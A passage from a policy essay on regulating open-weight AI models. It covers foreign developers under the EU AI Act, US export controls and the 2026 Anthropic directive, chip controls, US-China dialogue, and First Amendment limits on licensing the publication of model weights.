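A pre-release rule has no effect on a developer that can ignore it without consequence. Hedlin observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most capable open models are Chinese. An American law could therefore hold American developers to a high standard while people in the United States downloaded a more dangerous model from abroad.

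The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the European Union, including foreign developers. A foreign developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative there, even if the model is open. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the European market but another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the model's provider. This gives the regulator someone to hold responsible, but the company may know little about how the model was trained and cannot change what happened before publication.

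MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market and enforce it through hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. This would keep a banned model away from most businesses, which don't want to use illegal software, but it would do less to stop a criminal with a copy and private hardware. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which can save lives even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is fair up to a point, but one copy of the weights can supply everyone who wants them, unlike a gun, which can arm only one person at a time.

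In January 2025, the US Commerce Department created an export licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful models, classified as 4E091, but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reason, that the benefits of publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the department does not currently enforce the requirement even for closed weights.

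The department used a different power, a letter to a single company, to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, called the controls unprecedented. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt, because the weights stay on its servers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

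The American and Chinese approaches are almost opposites. The June order restricted access to hosted models, which their developer could monitor and withdraw, but left published weights exempt. China's draft would control transfers of the technology but not API access. China's distinction corresponds more closely to whether the developer loses control of the model, although automatic approval for open releases would remove most of its effect.

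R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint. Khawam likewise thinks they can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the clearest example. American limits on chip sales have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chip controls may delay a dangerous open model, giving defenders more time, but they do not require its developer to test it properly.

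The US government can also put a foreign developer on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. Uren (2026) expected the government to add some Chinese companies, mainly to protect American investment in frontier models (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The threat of being listed could give a developer a reason to be careful, but only if the government explained what precautions would keep it off the list.

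An article in Just Security argues that controls on American open models would force developers to check every customer's identity, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. A later article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That is a serious objection to a general ban, but a much weaker one to a requirement to test a few very capable models, which would leave most open releases alone.

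The most direct remedy is agreement between the two governments. AsiaOne reports that they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI in September 2026. Hedlin thinks a deal on open models would be easier if both countries published frontier weights, because each would then accept comparable limits. MacCarthy sees requirements for access to the American market as leverage. Neither idea guarantees that the two sides would verify each other's tests, but a shared minimum standard would weaken the excuse that a rival will publish anyway.

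### Free speech and permission to publish

A licence requirement for publishing weights would have the government decide while it could still prevent an irreversible mistake. In the United States, the requirement would face a serious objection under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing without official permission. They generally prefer to punish unlawful speech after publication, but that may be too late to prevent harm from open weights.

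Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Courts have dealt with a similar question about computer code. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, in *Bernstein v United States*, another appeals court had found that requiring a licence to export encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint. That court later withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

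Weights are harder to describe as a message than source code is, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand an argument. Developers can reply that researchers study weights and build on them, and that publishing them is a way to share scientific results. Courts also allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. So a law aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would be easier to defend than one aimed at political opinions in its output.

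Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Under the ruling, a censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, and to stop a film it had to go to court and carry the burden of proof. The court then had to rule promptly. An AI regulator could follow the same procedure if legislators gave it clear criteria and a deadline.

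These protections would change which models the regulator could stop. If the government must prove the danger quickly, it can block a model that testers have trained to carry out serious attacks, but probably not one whose abilities remain uncertain. A cautious developer would have to withhold an uncertain model voluntarily. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to finish certain tests before the regulator's deadline starts to run.

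Less direct rules carry less constitutional risk. California's law requires disclosure and leaves the decision to publish with the developer, although companies can also challenge laws that compel them to speak. Governments can also attach conditions to funding. Hedlin proposes that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards. Because the government would pay only after delivery, it could require tests with the safeguards removed. Developers that did not want the money could still publish without those tests.
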